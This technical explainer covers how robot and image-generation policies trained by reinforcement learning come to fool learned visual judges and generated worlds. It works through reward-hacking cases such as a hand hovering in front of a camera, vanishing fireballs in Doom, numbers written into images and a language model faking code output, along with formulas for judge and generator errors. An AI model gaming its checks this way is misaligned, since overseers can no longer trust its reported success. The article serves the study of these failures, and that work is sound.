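# How agents fool learned visual reward models and success detectors

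## Training a policy on images scored by a learned judge

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. The policy is the learned program that chooses the agent's actions based on its observations.

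Robot developers increasingly take the reward from a second learned model, a judge, which receives images of the rollout and returns a score. The judge is called a success detector if it outputs yes or no, and a visual reward model if it outputs a graded score, such as progress or probability of success. Either kind can produce a false positive by scoring a failed attempt as a success. A policy that learns to earn reward from false positives instead of doing the task is reward hacking.

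### Why use a judge at all

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot. Unlike a video game, this task has no built-in score, so they needed another way to record whether the arm had actually completed it. They used the position of the gripper. The arm began each attempt already holding the lid, and the attempt counted as a success if the gripper came within about 2.5 cm of a target point horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically. This rule doesn't check the lid itself. It works because the lid is in the gripper and the pot stays in the same place, so moving the pot would require a new rule.

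Most hand-made rewards for real robots are like this. Gumbsch and colleagues mention one that detects a placed object by tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image. The usual alternative is for a person to watch and label every attempt, which *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) names as one of the main things holding back reinforcement learning on physical robots. Better engineering would not remove another difficulty. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) points out that it can be unclear what counts as success, apart from the problem of recognising it in pixels. For example, it may be unclear whether a lid that sits slightly askew counts as being on the pot.

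A learned judge replaces the custom reward rule for each task with a plain-language instruction and a camera view, so one model can score tasks involving lids, drawers and cups.

### Kinds of judge

Some judges compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from images or text so that related items get similar lists. The network embeds the camera frame and the words "lid on the pot", and the reward is the similarity between the two lists. A variant called RoboCLIP compares a video of the attempt with a video of a demonstration. Gumbsch and colleagues found that RoboCLIP's scores for successful demonstrations of the same task differed by up to three orders of magnitude, and they had to rescale the scores before training.

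Other judges are classifiers that developers train on attempts with human labels. Du and colleagues describe one, built for a simulated household, that takes 32 frames and the instruction and outputs the likelihood that the episode succeeded. Developers must then choose a cut-off above which the likelihood counts as a success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the success values that a released robot model predicts. On one set of simulated tasks, only 2.5% of failed attempts scored above it, but 99.7% of successful attempts fell short of it too. The AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with 0.5 being chance. It was 0.48 on those tasks, so moving the cut-off would not have made the scores reliable.

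A third approach is to ask a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and can answer questions about the images, whether the attempt succeeded. Du and colleagues frame success detection this way, as a question about a short clip. In the version that Gumbsch and colleagues use as a baseline, the VLM is given five frames and the instruction, and must reply with only 1 or 0. This requires no labels for the new task, but five frames leave out much of the attempt.

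The last common type returns progress. Lee and colleagues trained a model to grade the end of an episode from 1 to 5. *Robometer* (2026) has one output for progress and another for success. *Robometer*'s training target for progress is the share of the recording that has elapsed, so a frame 60% of the way through a demonstration is labelled 60% complete. Generative Value Learning prompts a VLM for a completion percentage for each frame. It shuffles the frames first because a model given them in order could produce rising percentages from the order alone.

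### Where the frames come from

The images may come from a camera pointed at a real robot. They show the scene accurately, within the limits of one viewpoint, but every attempt takes time and wears down the robot.

A physics simulator is cheaper, and it also lets researchers look up the true outcome, because the program tracks the position of every object. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes how LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, tests a task's goal conditions against the simulator's state after every control step. *AnyTask* (2025) includes a check for a skillet lid, which passes if the robot has let go and the lid lies within 5 cm of its target in the horizontal plane. Unlike the gripper rule for the real pot, this check tests the lid itself. Researchers can withhold the true outcome from the policy, train on the judge's score alone, and compare the score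 with the outcome afterwards. They also have to make sure the outcome doesn't leak through other signals. LIBERO normally ends an episode as soon as the task succeeds, and Gumbsch and colleagues switched off early endings in their own simulated tasks because the length of an episode would have revealed whether the task had succeeded.

The third source is a generator, or world model, which is a learned video model that predicts the next frames from past frames and the agent's actions. It needs only a starting image, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes a generator that takes a few recent frames and a block of upcoming actions and produces one new frame per action. It then slides its window forward over the new frames and produces the next block. In a later version of the system, the window holds 20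 frames and a rollout can run for 40 steps, so for roughly the second half of a long rollout the generator works only from its own output. A small mistake in one block becomes part of the input for the next. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange that vanishes during handling and an object that turns into a different one.

A video generator also outputs only pixels, with no list of object positions that a programmed checker could use. Quevedo and colleagues therefore passed the generated frames to a VLM, and for the same reason, training in generated video nearly always means training against a learned judge.

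### One training step

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs the entire loop inside a generator. Its policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.

The step starts from one image and one instruction. The policy chooses five actions, the generator generates the frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next five actions from those frames. This repeats for up to 40 steps. The system produces eight such rollouts from the same start, which differ because the policy samples its actions with some randomness. A VLM, here GPT-4o, then receives frames from each rollout and gives a reward of 1 for a completed task or 0 for a failure. *Physical Canvas* (2026) uses a similar setup, also with eight rollouts from one starting condition, and keeps both the generator and the judge frozen while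 the policy trains. Because the judge is frozen, any mistake it makes at the start of training is still there at the end, after the policy has had many more chances to run into it.

What remains is to turn eight payments into a change in the policy. Both systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced for training language models on mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO rewards each rollout by comparison with the others from the same starting point. For a group of K rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of rollout k is

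$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where μ is the mean reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Sharma and colleagues apply the same advantage to every time step of the rollout, so the algorithm has no notion of which moment earned the payment.

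Now suppose that the judge gives a reward of 1 to two of the eight rollouts, one in which the lid is on the pot and one in which it has landed beside the pot, and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5, so the standard deviation is √(1.5/7), or about 0.46. Each rewarded rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.46, or about +1.62, and each of the other six gets about −0.54. (The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by eight instead of seven gives +1.73 and −0.58.) The update reinforces the false success as strongly as the real one. GRPO limits how far a single update can shift the probability of an action, but the limit is the same for both rollouts.

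On hard tasks, a false positive carries the most weight when the policy rarely succeeds, which is also when it most needs training. Suppose all eight attempts fail. A perfect judge gives each a reward of zero, and Sharma and colleagues discard groups in which every reward is the same, so the policy learns nothing from that start. If the judge wrongly marks one attempt as a success, the group stays in the training data and that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.47, one and a half times that of the real success in the previous example.

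Missed successes also harm training. If one of the six unrewarded rollouts in the first example had put the lid on properly but been scored as a failure, its advantage would have been −0.54, and the update would have pushed the policy away from a correct solution.

### Three routes to a false success

When a judge rewards an attempt that failed, or that would have failed on a real robot, the error can come from different sources.

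The judge may reach the wrong verdict on frames that show the scene accurately. Gumbsch and colleagues saw this in pick-and-place tasks, where a VLM often reported success while the robot was still picking the object up. A wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, can lead to the same mistake. One LIBERO task is to put the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket, and another is to put the alphabet soup and the cream cheese box in the basket. A judge that only detects two groceries in a basket will pass either result for either task.

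The judge may also read the frames correctly when the frames are false. In a hallucinated success, generated frames show a task completed by actions that would fail in reality. *MiraBench* (2026) documents a case in which the robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean grasp and lift. Xu and colleagues ran a perturbed sequence of actions on a physical arm and it failed, while the generator predicted an apparent success. A careful human would have scored both generated videos as successes. Improving the judge's perception would not help, because the frames contain no evidence of failure.

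Finally, the judge may misread a visual artifact that the generator made. Suppose the generated lid smears and disappears near the rim of the pot. The frames do not show a closed pot, but the judge may assume that the lid is on. Either model could have prevented this error. The prompt that Sharma and colleagues give GPT-4o warns that the video may contain artifacts. This warning is sensible, but it could also lead the judge to excuse a failure because the picture looks strange.

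All three errors can occur with a generator, whereas a camera or a physics simulator allows only the misreading of faithful frames. A success rate alone doesn't show which error occurred. Quevedo and colleagues added noise to a policy's actions until it succeeded in 9% of attempts in LIBERO, but the success rate measured with their generator and judge was 50%. The same judge had passed none of the failed attempts in a test on LIBERO's own frames, so the generated frames are the more likely cause of the gap. One would have to look at those frames to tell whether they showed clean successes or confusing smears.

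### Selection is enough

A policy can learn to fool the judge without intending to deceive anyone or representing the judge at all. The policy samples actions with some randomness, and occasionally a sample produces an image that the judge scores too highly. The update then makes those actions more likely, so the next group of eight contains more of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model tends to be accurate on behaviour that was common in its training data, but optimisation moves the policy away from that behaviour, to where high scores are less reliable. The survey covers language models that reason about how people evaluate them, but it also lists exploits of camera angle, which a robot can find by chance.

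A judge's false positives are dangerous when the policy can reproduce them. Purely random errors would fall on different actions each time and largely cancel out over many updates. A low false-positive rate on a fixed set of videos is therefore less reassuring than it looks, particularly if the judge also rarely recognises real successes. Gumbsch and colleagues tested a VLM on clips from three demonstrations of placing a nut on a peg. It passed 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet in place and only 0.6% of those in which it was. When they trained a policy on a VLM's verdicts for this task, the reward rose while true success stayed at zero. They designed that run to expose the problem by using a verdict at every time step instead of one per episode, which gives a policy many more chances to exploit errors. Still, a reward that favours unfinished attempts over finished ones will teach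 a policy not to finish the task.

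## Reported cases of policies that fooled a camera, a judge or a generated world

Gumbsch and colleagues deliberately produced their failing nut policy, but most known cases were accidents that researchers discovered when they watched the videos and found that the score had gone up for the wrong reason. Researchers mostly share such stories by word of mouth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 of them from across machine learning, including 16 that had not been published before.

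A single reported case shows that ordinary training can find a particular exploit, but not how often this happens, because researchers rarely report runs without exploits. Each case also involves only one judge and one task, so a fix that worked there may not work elsewhere.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training agents without a programmed reward. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people watched on a screen and judged its behaviour. The policy learned to hold the hand in front of the object without gripping it, which looked like a grasp on the screen and fooled the raters.

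The picture was accurate, but a camera image doesn't record distance. Everything along one line of sight lands on the same pixel, so a hand closed around a ball can look much like a hand hovering in front of it. People usually tell these apart by looking at shadows, moving their heads, or waiting to see whether the ball rises with the hand. These raters had a single fixed viewpoint, and the project's clips lasted only one to two seconds.

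The raters did not hand out the reward themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method behind the post. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the totals explain the person's choices:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

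Here R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The policy then trains on the predicted reward. Suppose the raters can't tell a fake grasp from a real one and pick each half the time. The formula fits those choices only if R₁ = R₂, so the fake grasp gets the same reward as the real one. The fake grasp is also far easier, since the policy only has to move the hand to the right place, without learning to control the fingers.

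The method's safeguards addressed other problems. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This accounts for carelessness but not for an illusion that fools everyone, and it can even increase the reward for the illusion. If raters prefer the fake grasp to an obvious miss in 90% of comparisons, the formula without this assumption fits a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. With the assumption, the gap grows to ln 17, or about 2.8, because the model attributes some of the votes for the obvious miss to chance.

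The researchers also kept collecting labels throughout training. When they gathered all the labels at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to very long rallies. Fresh labels help with this problem because a person can see that an endless rally is pointless. They didn't help with the hand, because people who saw the new behaviour liked it.

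The reward predictor can learn this error even if it doesn't take images as input. In the paper's other simulated robot tasks, it received the simulator's measurements, such as positions and velocities. A predictor with that information could in principle distinguish a grasp from a hovering hand, but labels from fooled raters would train it not to.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth. The post gives no figures for how often the policy fooled the raters or how completely the lines prevented it. A VLM that judges frames from one camera faces the same ambiguity about depth, and adding such lines is impractical in most kitchens.

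### The Doom level

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe a case in *World Models* where the picture itself was false. They trained a policy to play a level of the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of Doom played at random and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It also predicted whether the player had just died, so the same network generated the game and scored it. They then trained a tiny policy, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this generated game.

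In early runs, the policy found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. The generator had learned from random play, and the policy had steered it into situations that were rare in that data, where its predictions were wrong. The policy also had the unusual advantage of receiving the generator's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory. A robot policy that sees only generated frames doesn't have this information.

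Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the generated game more random. The generator outputs several possible continuations, each with a weight, and samples one. A temperature setting, τ, controls the sampling. Values below 1 favour the most likely continuation, and values above 1 make the others more likely to be chosen. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each policy 100 times in the real game.

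| Temperature | Score in the generated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best on public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy survives almost the full minute in the generated game but dies in the real game about as quickly as a player pressing buttons at random. Choosing among the five policies by their scores in the generated game would select the one that performs worst in the real game.

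Some simplified arithmetic shows why. Suppose the generator gives a 10% weight to a continuation in which a monster fires and 90% to one in which it doesn't. The usual way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each weight to the power 1/τ and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The 10% then shrinks to about 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber did find that at τ = 0.1 the monsters failed to shoot whatever the player did. Standing still would therefore also have earned the near-perfect score in the first row, so that score is evidence of a broken generator more than of a resourceful policy.

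Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back. In the example, the 10% becomes about 13% at τ = 1.15. It also makes exploits less reliable, because a movement that extinguishes a fireball only if the generator responds in one exact way will stop working when the response varies between rollouts. Dodging still works in most versions of the game. But at high temperatures the fireballs move unpredictably, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. At τ = 1.30 the real score fell back to 753, although the results were much more consistent.

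Even at the best setting, the generated game was inaccurate and could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. A later version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), attributes the good transfer to the difficulty of the generated game, since an agent that can survive there can do well in the less noisy original. This is encouraging for robotics because it means an inaccurate generator can still be useful, as long as the policy can't rely on its errors. But Ha and Schmidhuber could only tell that 1.15 was the best setting by playing the real game 100 times for each temperature, which would be much harder to do with a physical arm.

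### The written number

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), the policy is an image generator, so it makes the image that the judge scores. Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into an image over 50 small steps. They treated each step as an action and gave a reward for the finished image.

In one experiment, an image generator earned reward for images that matched the prompt. LLaVA, an early open VLM, described each image in words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

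The reward goes up when LLaVA's description contains the right number of turtles, and LLaVA could get that number from writing in the image as well as from the animals. The term for exploiting this weakness, "typographic attack", was already in use by 2021. A person would have noticed the bad spelling at once, but the generator only needed shapes that LLaVA could read. Once LLaVA read them as "six", better spelling could add little reward.

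The same judge, LLaVA, worked well on prompts about activities. When Black and colleagues asked for animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, the images came to match the prompts much better, and the trained model could draw a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model had never managed. LLaVA had judged quantities poorly, so a good result on one kind of question did not guarantee a good result on another. Even on the activity prompts, nearly all the images drifted towards cartoons. Black and colleagues offer two guesses why, one of which is that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. If so, training partly made the images easier for LLaVA to recognise, without necessarily making them more correct.

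They did not measure how often the generator wrote numbers. They handled such failures by looking through each model's saved versions and picking the last one from before the model deteriorated, which works only if a person is checking.

An image generator can put letters anywhere in an image, but a robot policy trained in generated video chooses only the actions, so it can't write "lid on pot" across the frame. The policy can still learn which actions lead to a smeared lid in the video that the judge accepts.

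### More recent cases

Unwanted text in generated images has remained a problem since LLaVA became obsolete. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, and describes an extra check for it. For exploits that don't show in a single image, such as a gradual drift towards photorealism, the check compares the image with one that the original, frozen model produced from the same prompt. A single VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, runs all of these checks and also scores the ordinary checklist of requirements. Asking the VLM about a specific exploit can catch what a general question misses, but someone has to notice the exploit first.

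Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image generator against a model of human preferences, an object detector and a multimodal model that checks images against prompts, first separately and then with the first two combined. Every version produced deformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, pairing a clean image with a visibly flawed one for the same prompt. The preference model scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. The multimodal model gave both images the same score in 149 pairs. Such scores give a generator little reward for avoiding deformities. These judges are fairly small and specialised, and a large current VLM might do better.

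In the recent case closest to robotics, *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a video generator to solve mazes by turning a picture of a maze into a video of a ball travelling to the goal. With a VLM as the judge, the generator learned to make convincing videos that scored well without solving the maze. Liu and colleagues replaced the VLM with a program that tracks the ball and compares its path with the known solution. They also penalised videos in which walls change or vanish, because a generator can get through a maze by erasing a wall. With the new reward, the share of exactly correct paths on regular mazes rose to 61.1%, from 33.3% before reinforcement learning, but on irregular mazes it fell from 56.9% to 47.9%. The method also requires knowing the correct path in advance, which is easy for a maze but rarely possible for household tasks.

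Agents can also fool programmed checks that rely on appearances. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2024 case from NetHack, a dungeon game in which an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40% by staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program counted this as success because it checked the displayed symbol. Earlier agents had trained on the same task without finding this exploit. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because it explored better. If so, a check that has held up against weak policies may still fail against a stronger one.

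## How generator errors and judge errors combine in theory

A judge can train a good policy despite a high error rate, or ruin one despite a low error rate, depending on which attempts it gets wrong and whether the policy can learn to produce more of them. In the simplest case, the judge is equally likely to mistake any failure for a success. Adding a generator, lengthening the rollouts or letting the policy adapt to its reward complicates this case. The worked examples use invented numbers except where they name an experiment.

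### A judge with constant error rates

Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to a share t of real successes and to a share f of failures. If a policy succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its expected reward is

$$p\,t + (1-p)\,f = f + (t-f)\,p$$

If t is greater than f, a policy that succeeds more often has a higher expected reward, so the judge ranks policies correctly despite its mistakes. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.22, and one that succeeds 30% of the time gets 0.305. If t equals f, the reward gives no information about success. If t is smaller than f, failures get a higher expected reward than successes, as with the VLM that passed unplaced nuts more often than placed ones.

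*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the same formula in a survey of 58 studies, mostly of language models trained on automatically checked answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the standalone f term cancels and the learning signal is proportional to t − f. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

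| Correct programs rewarded (t) | Wrong programs rewarded (f) | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Even a checker that rewarded 70% of wrong programs improved the model, because it rewarded all the correct ones. A checker that was only slightly worse than chance destroyed the model's ability. The theory of Rad and colleagues also predicts that the model reaches the same final performance with any positive t − f, but more slowly when t − f is smaller. Their runs stopped after 1,410 updates, too early to confirm this.

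### Errors that fall on one kind of failure

The false-positive rate f is an average over the failures the policy produces, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the judge. Suppose a robot has to put a lid on a pot. Before training, it succeeds in 20% of attempts, puts the lid down beside the pot in 4%, and never lifts it in 76%. The judge passes 60% of the attempts that leave the lid beside the pot and 2% of those that never lift it. So f is (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.02)/0.8, or about 5%, which looks harmless.

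Training might produce either of two policies. The first succeeds in 30% of attempts and otherwise never lifts the lid, so its average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.28. The second succeeds in only 10%, puts the lid beside the pot in 50% and never lifts it in 40%, so its average reward is 0.09 + 0.30 + 0.008, or about 0.40. The second policy gets more reward even though it succeeds a third as often. The same judge has a false-positive rate of 2% on the first policy's failures and 34% on the second's.

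Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic because they depend on what the attempt looks like, whereas random errors depend only on whether it was right or wrong. The researchers trained two small language models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker to which they had added controlled errors. Random errors mostly just slowed the training, but accepting any answer that contained a particular word lowered the final accuracy. When the word was "python", a model learned to write fake code and make up its output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with that word and still do the sum.

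Two measurements taken before training helped predict the damage: how often the model already produced the rewarded pattern, and whether answers with the pattern were more or less likely to be right. Frequent patterns that went with wrong answers caused collapse, while rare patterns tended to die out before training could amplify them. A lid beside the pot can't be on the pot, so this error resembles "python" more than "Certainly". The main uncertainty is how often the robot leaves the lid there at the start of training.

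A checker with a lower error rate can even do more harm. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number on either side. When Egashira and colleagues restricted the accepted errors to one side, the initial false-positive rate fell but training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model consistently towards overestimating or underestimating.

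The judge's errors can also change because the policy gets better. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker language models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. In the notation above, f rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

### A generator and a judge in series

When a generator replaces the camera, the reward for an attempt depends on two imperfect models in sequence, the generator and the judge. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, in which the judge is a small classifier.

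Let h be the probability that the generator shows a failure as a success, and g the probability that it shows a success correctly. A failure then earns a reward if the generator hallucinates a success and the judge accepts it, or if the generator shows the failure and the judge misreads it:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{failure}) = h\,t + (1-h)\,f$$

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{success}) = g\,t + (1-g)\,f$$

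Subtracting the first line from the second gives (g − h)(t − f), so the generator's errors shrink the learning signal by a factor of g − h and the judge's errors shrink it by a factor of t − f. If the generator shows success equally often whatever the robot does, then g = h and the learning signal is zero, however accurate the judge is.

Suppose a policy truly succeeds 20% of the time. The generator shows 90% of successes correctly and turns 10% of failures into successes. The judge accepts 90% of the successes it is shown (t = 0.9) and 5% of the failures (f = 0.05). A true failure then earns a reward with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, and a true success with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815.

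| Out of 100 attempts | Faithful frames | Generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded successes | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Rewarded failures | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Real successes among rewarded attempts | 82% | 60% |

Of the 10.8 rewarded failures, 7.2 are hallucinated successes that the judge read correctly and 3.6 are failures that it misread. A perfect judge would raise the share of real successes to only 69%, while a perfect generator would bring it back to 82%. In this example, the developers should work on the generator first.

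The learning signal is still positive, at 0.815 − 0.135 = 0.68, so training would go in the right direction if the errors fell evenly on all failures. But on hard tasks, generated frames make the rewards much less trustworthy. When the policy truly succeeds on 5% of attempts, real successes make up 49% of rewarded attempts with faithful frames and only 24% with generated ones. If the policy cannot yet do the task at all, every rewarded attempt is a false success, and training reinforces a failure. The chance that a GRPO group of eight contains at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, with faithful frames and 1 − 0.865⁸, or about 69%, with generated ones.

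### When the two errors depend on each other

These formulas assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the frames show success or failure. Under this assumption, the judge would misclassify a generated picture of an open pot exactly as often as a photograph of one. Visual artifacts break this independence assumption because they are rare in photographs and may confuse the judge.

Suppose that in a fifth of the failures that the generator doesn't turn into successes, the lid smears near the rim of the pot, and that the judge passes half of these smears. A failure now earns a reward with probability

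$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.216$$

This is well above the 0.135 that the independent model predicts. If the smears don't affect successes, the share of real successes among rewarded attempts falls from 60% to about 49%.

Testing the generator and the judge separately would miss these extra errors. A test of the judge on camera images would correctly give f = 0.05, and a person watching the generated videos would correctly find h = 0.1, because a smear isn't a picture of a closed pot. Finding the extra errors requires running the judge on generated videos of attempts whose true outcomes are known. Dependence can also reduce false rewards, for example if the judge rejects anything that looks odd. But such a judge would also reject smeared videos of real successes.

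### Longer rollouts

So far h has been a single number for the whole attempt, but it should grow with the rollout's length because the generator's errors build up. The simulation lemma, a standard result, gives an upper bound on how fast it grows.

Fix one policy and run it for H steps, both in the real world and in the generator. Assume that a perfect observer could read the true outcome from the real frames. Let y be that observer's verdict on a video and r the judge's verdict. The imagined success rate is the average of r over generated videos, and the true success rate is the average of y over real ones. Adding and subtracting the average of y over generated videos splits the gap into two parts:

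$$\mathbb{E}_{gen}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{real}[y] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{gen}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{gen}[y]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{gen}[y] - \mathbb{E}_{real}[y]\big)$$

The first bracket can't be larger than the share of generated videos that the judge misreads. Call this share ε_judge.

The second bracket comes from the generator alone. Suppose that, from any situation, the generator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by at most ε_gen in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. One can then pair up real and generated rollouts so that, as long as a pair has matched so far, it also matches at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε_gen. The chance that a pair still matches after H steps is at least (1 − ε_gen)^H. Matching videos show the same outcome, so the second bracket is at most 1 − (1 − ε_gen)^H, which is never more than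 Hε_gen. Together,

$$|\text{imagined success} - \text{true success}| \le \varepsilon_{judge} + H\,\varepsilon_{gen}$$

With a perfect judge, 40 steps and an error of 1% per step, the bound is 40 percentage points, or 33 without the final simplification. At 3% per step, the simplified bound exceeds 100 points and is therefore useless, but the bound without the simplification is 70.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also track the overlap between the two processes and prove that their bound cannot be improved in general. In a robot version of their example, a lid has a 1% chance of slipping from the gripper at each step in reality but never slips in the generator. After 40 steps, every imagined lid is still in the gripper, compared with 67% of the real ones, which is exactly the 33-point gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms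 for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator rather than from better analysis.

The horizon matters more when the judge gives a verdict at every step. One early mistake can spoil all the later verdicts, so the possible gap in total reward grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some researchers keep rollouts in a learned model to fewer than ten steps.

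The bound describes the worst case, and in practice imagined successes and imagined failures may partly cancel. It is also useless when applied to raw pixels. If a generator gets the colour of the table slightly wrong in every frame, its output never matches reality and ε_gen is 1, yet the robot may behave in exactly the same way. ε_gen therefore has to count only the errors that affect later events or the verdict, such as a slipping lid, and nobody has a standard way to measure that.

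### The bound is for one policy

The more serious limitation is that developers can measure these errors only for policies they already have. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states the lemma as a sum of one-step errors, averaged over the situations the policy visits. Training changes the policy and therefore the situations in the average, as it did with the Doom policy that stopped the monsters from firing.

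*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of the lemma with an extra term for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the generator's training data. This shift can have a large effect. On one group of LIBERO tasks, Jiang and colleagues reached 81.5% success after retraining the generator once on rollouts from the partly trained policy, compared with 71.0% without retraining.

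If every policy's score in the generator were within Δ of its real score, training in the generator would select a policy at most 2Δ worse than the policy that is best in reality, as Lobel and Parr show. The best policy would lose at most Δ when scored in the generator. The selected policy must score at least as well there, and it can lose at most another Δ in reality. But a test on recorded attempts measures the average error for the policies that produced the recordings, which is weak evidence of the error for the policy that training will find.

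### How training reweights outcomes

One can predict the direction in which training will move a policy from the rewards that its current attempts earn. Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, times a constant β. Training then maximises

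$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where τ is a rollout. Define a new distribution that multiplies the starting probability of each rollout by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau} \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Solving this for r(τ) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy under the penalty, and training amounts to reweighting the attempts the policy already makes.

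Now group the rollouts by outcome c, such as "lid on pot" or "lid beside pot". If β is large, optimisation is weak and e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β. The new share of outcome c is then approximately

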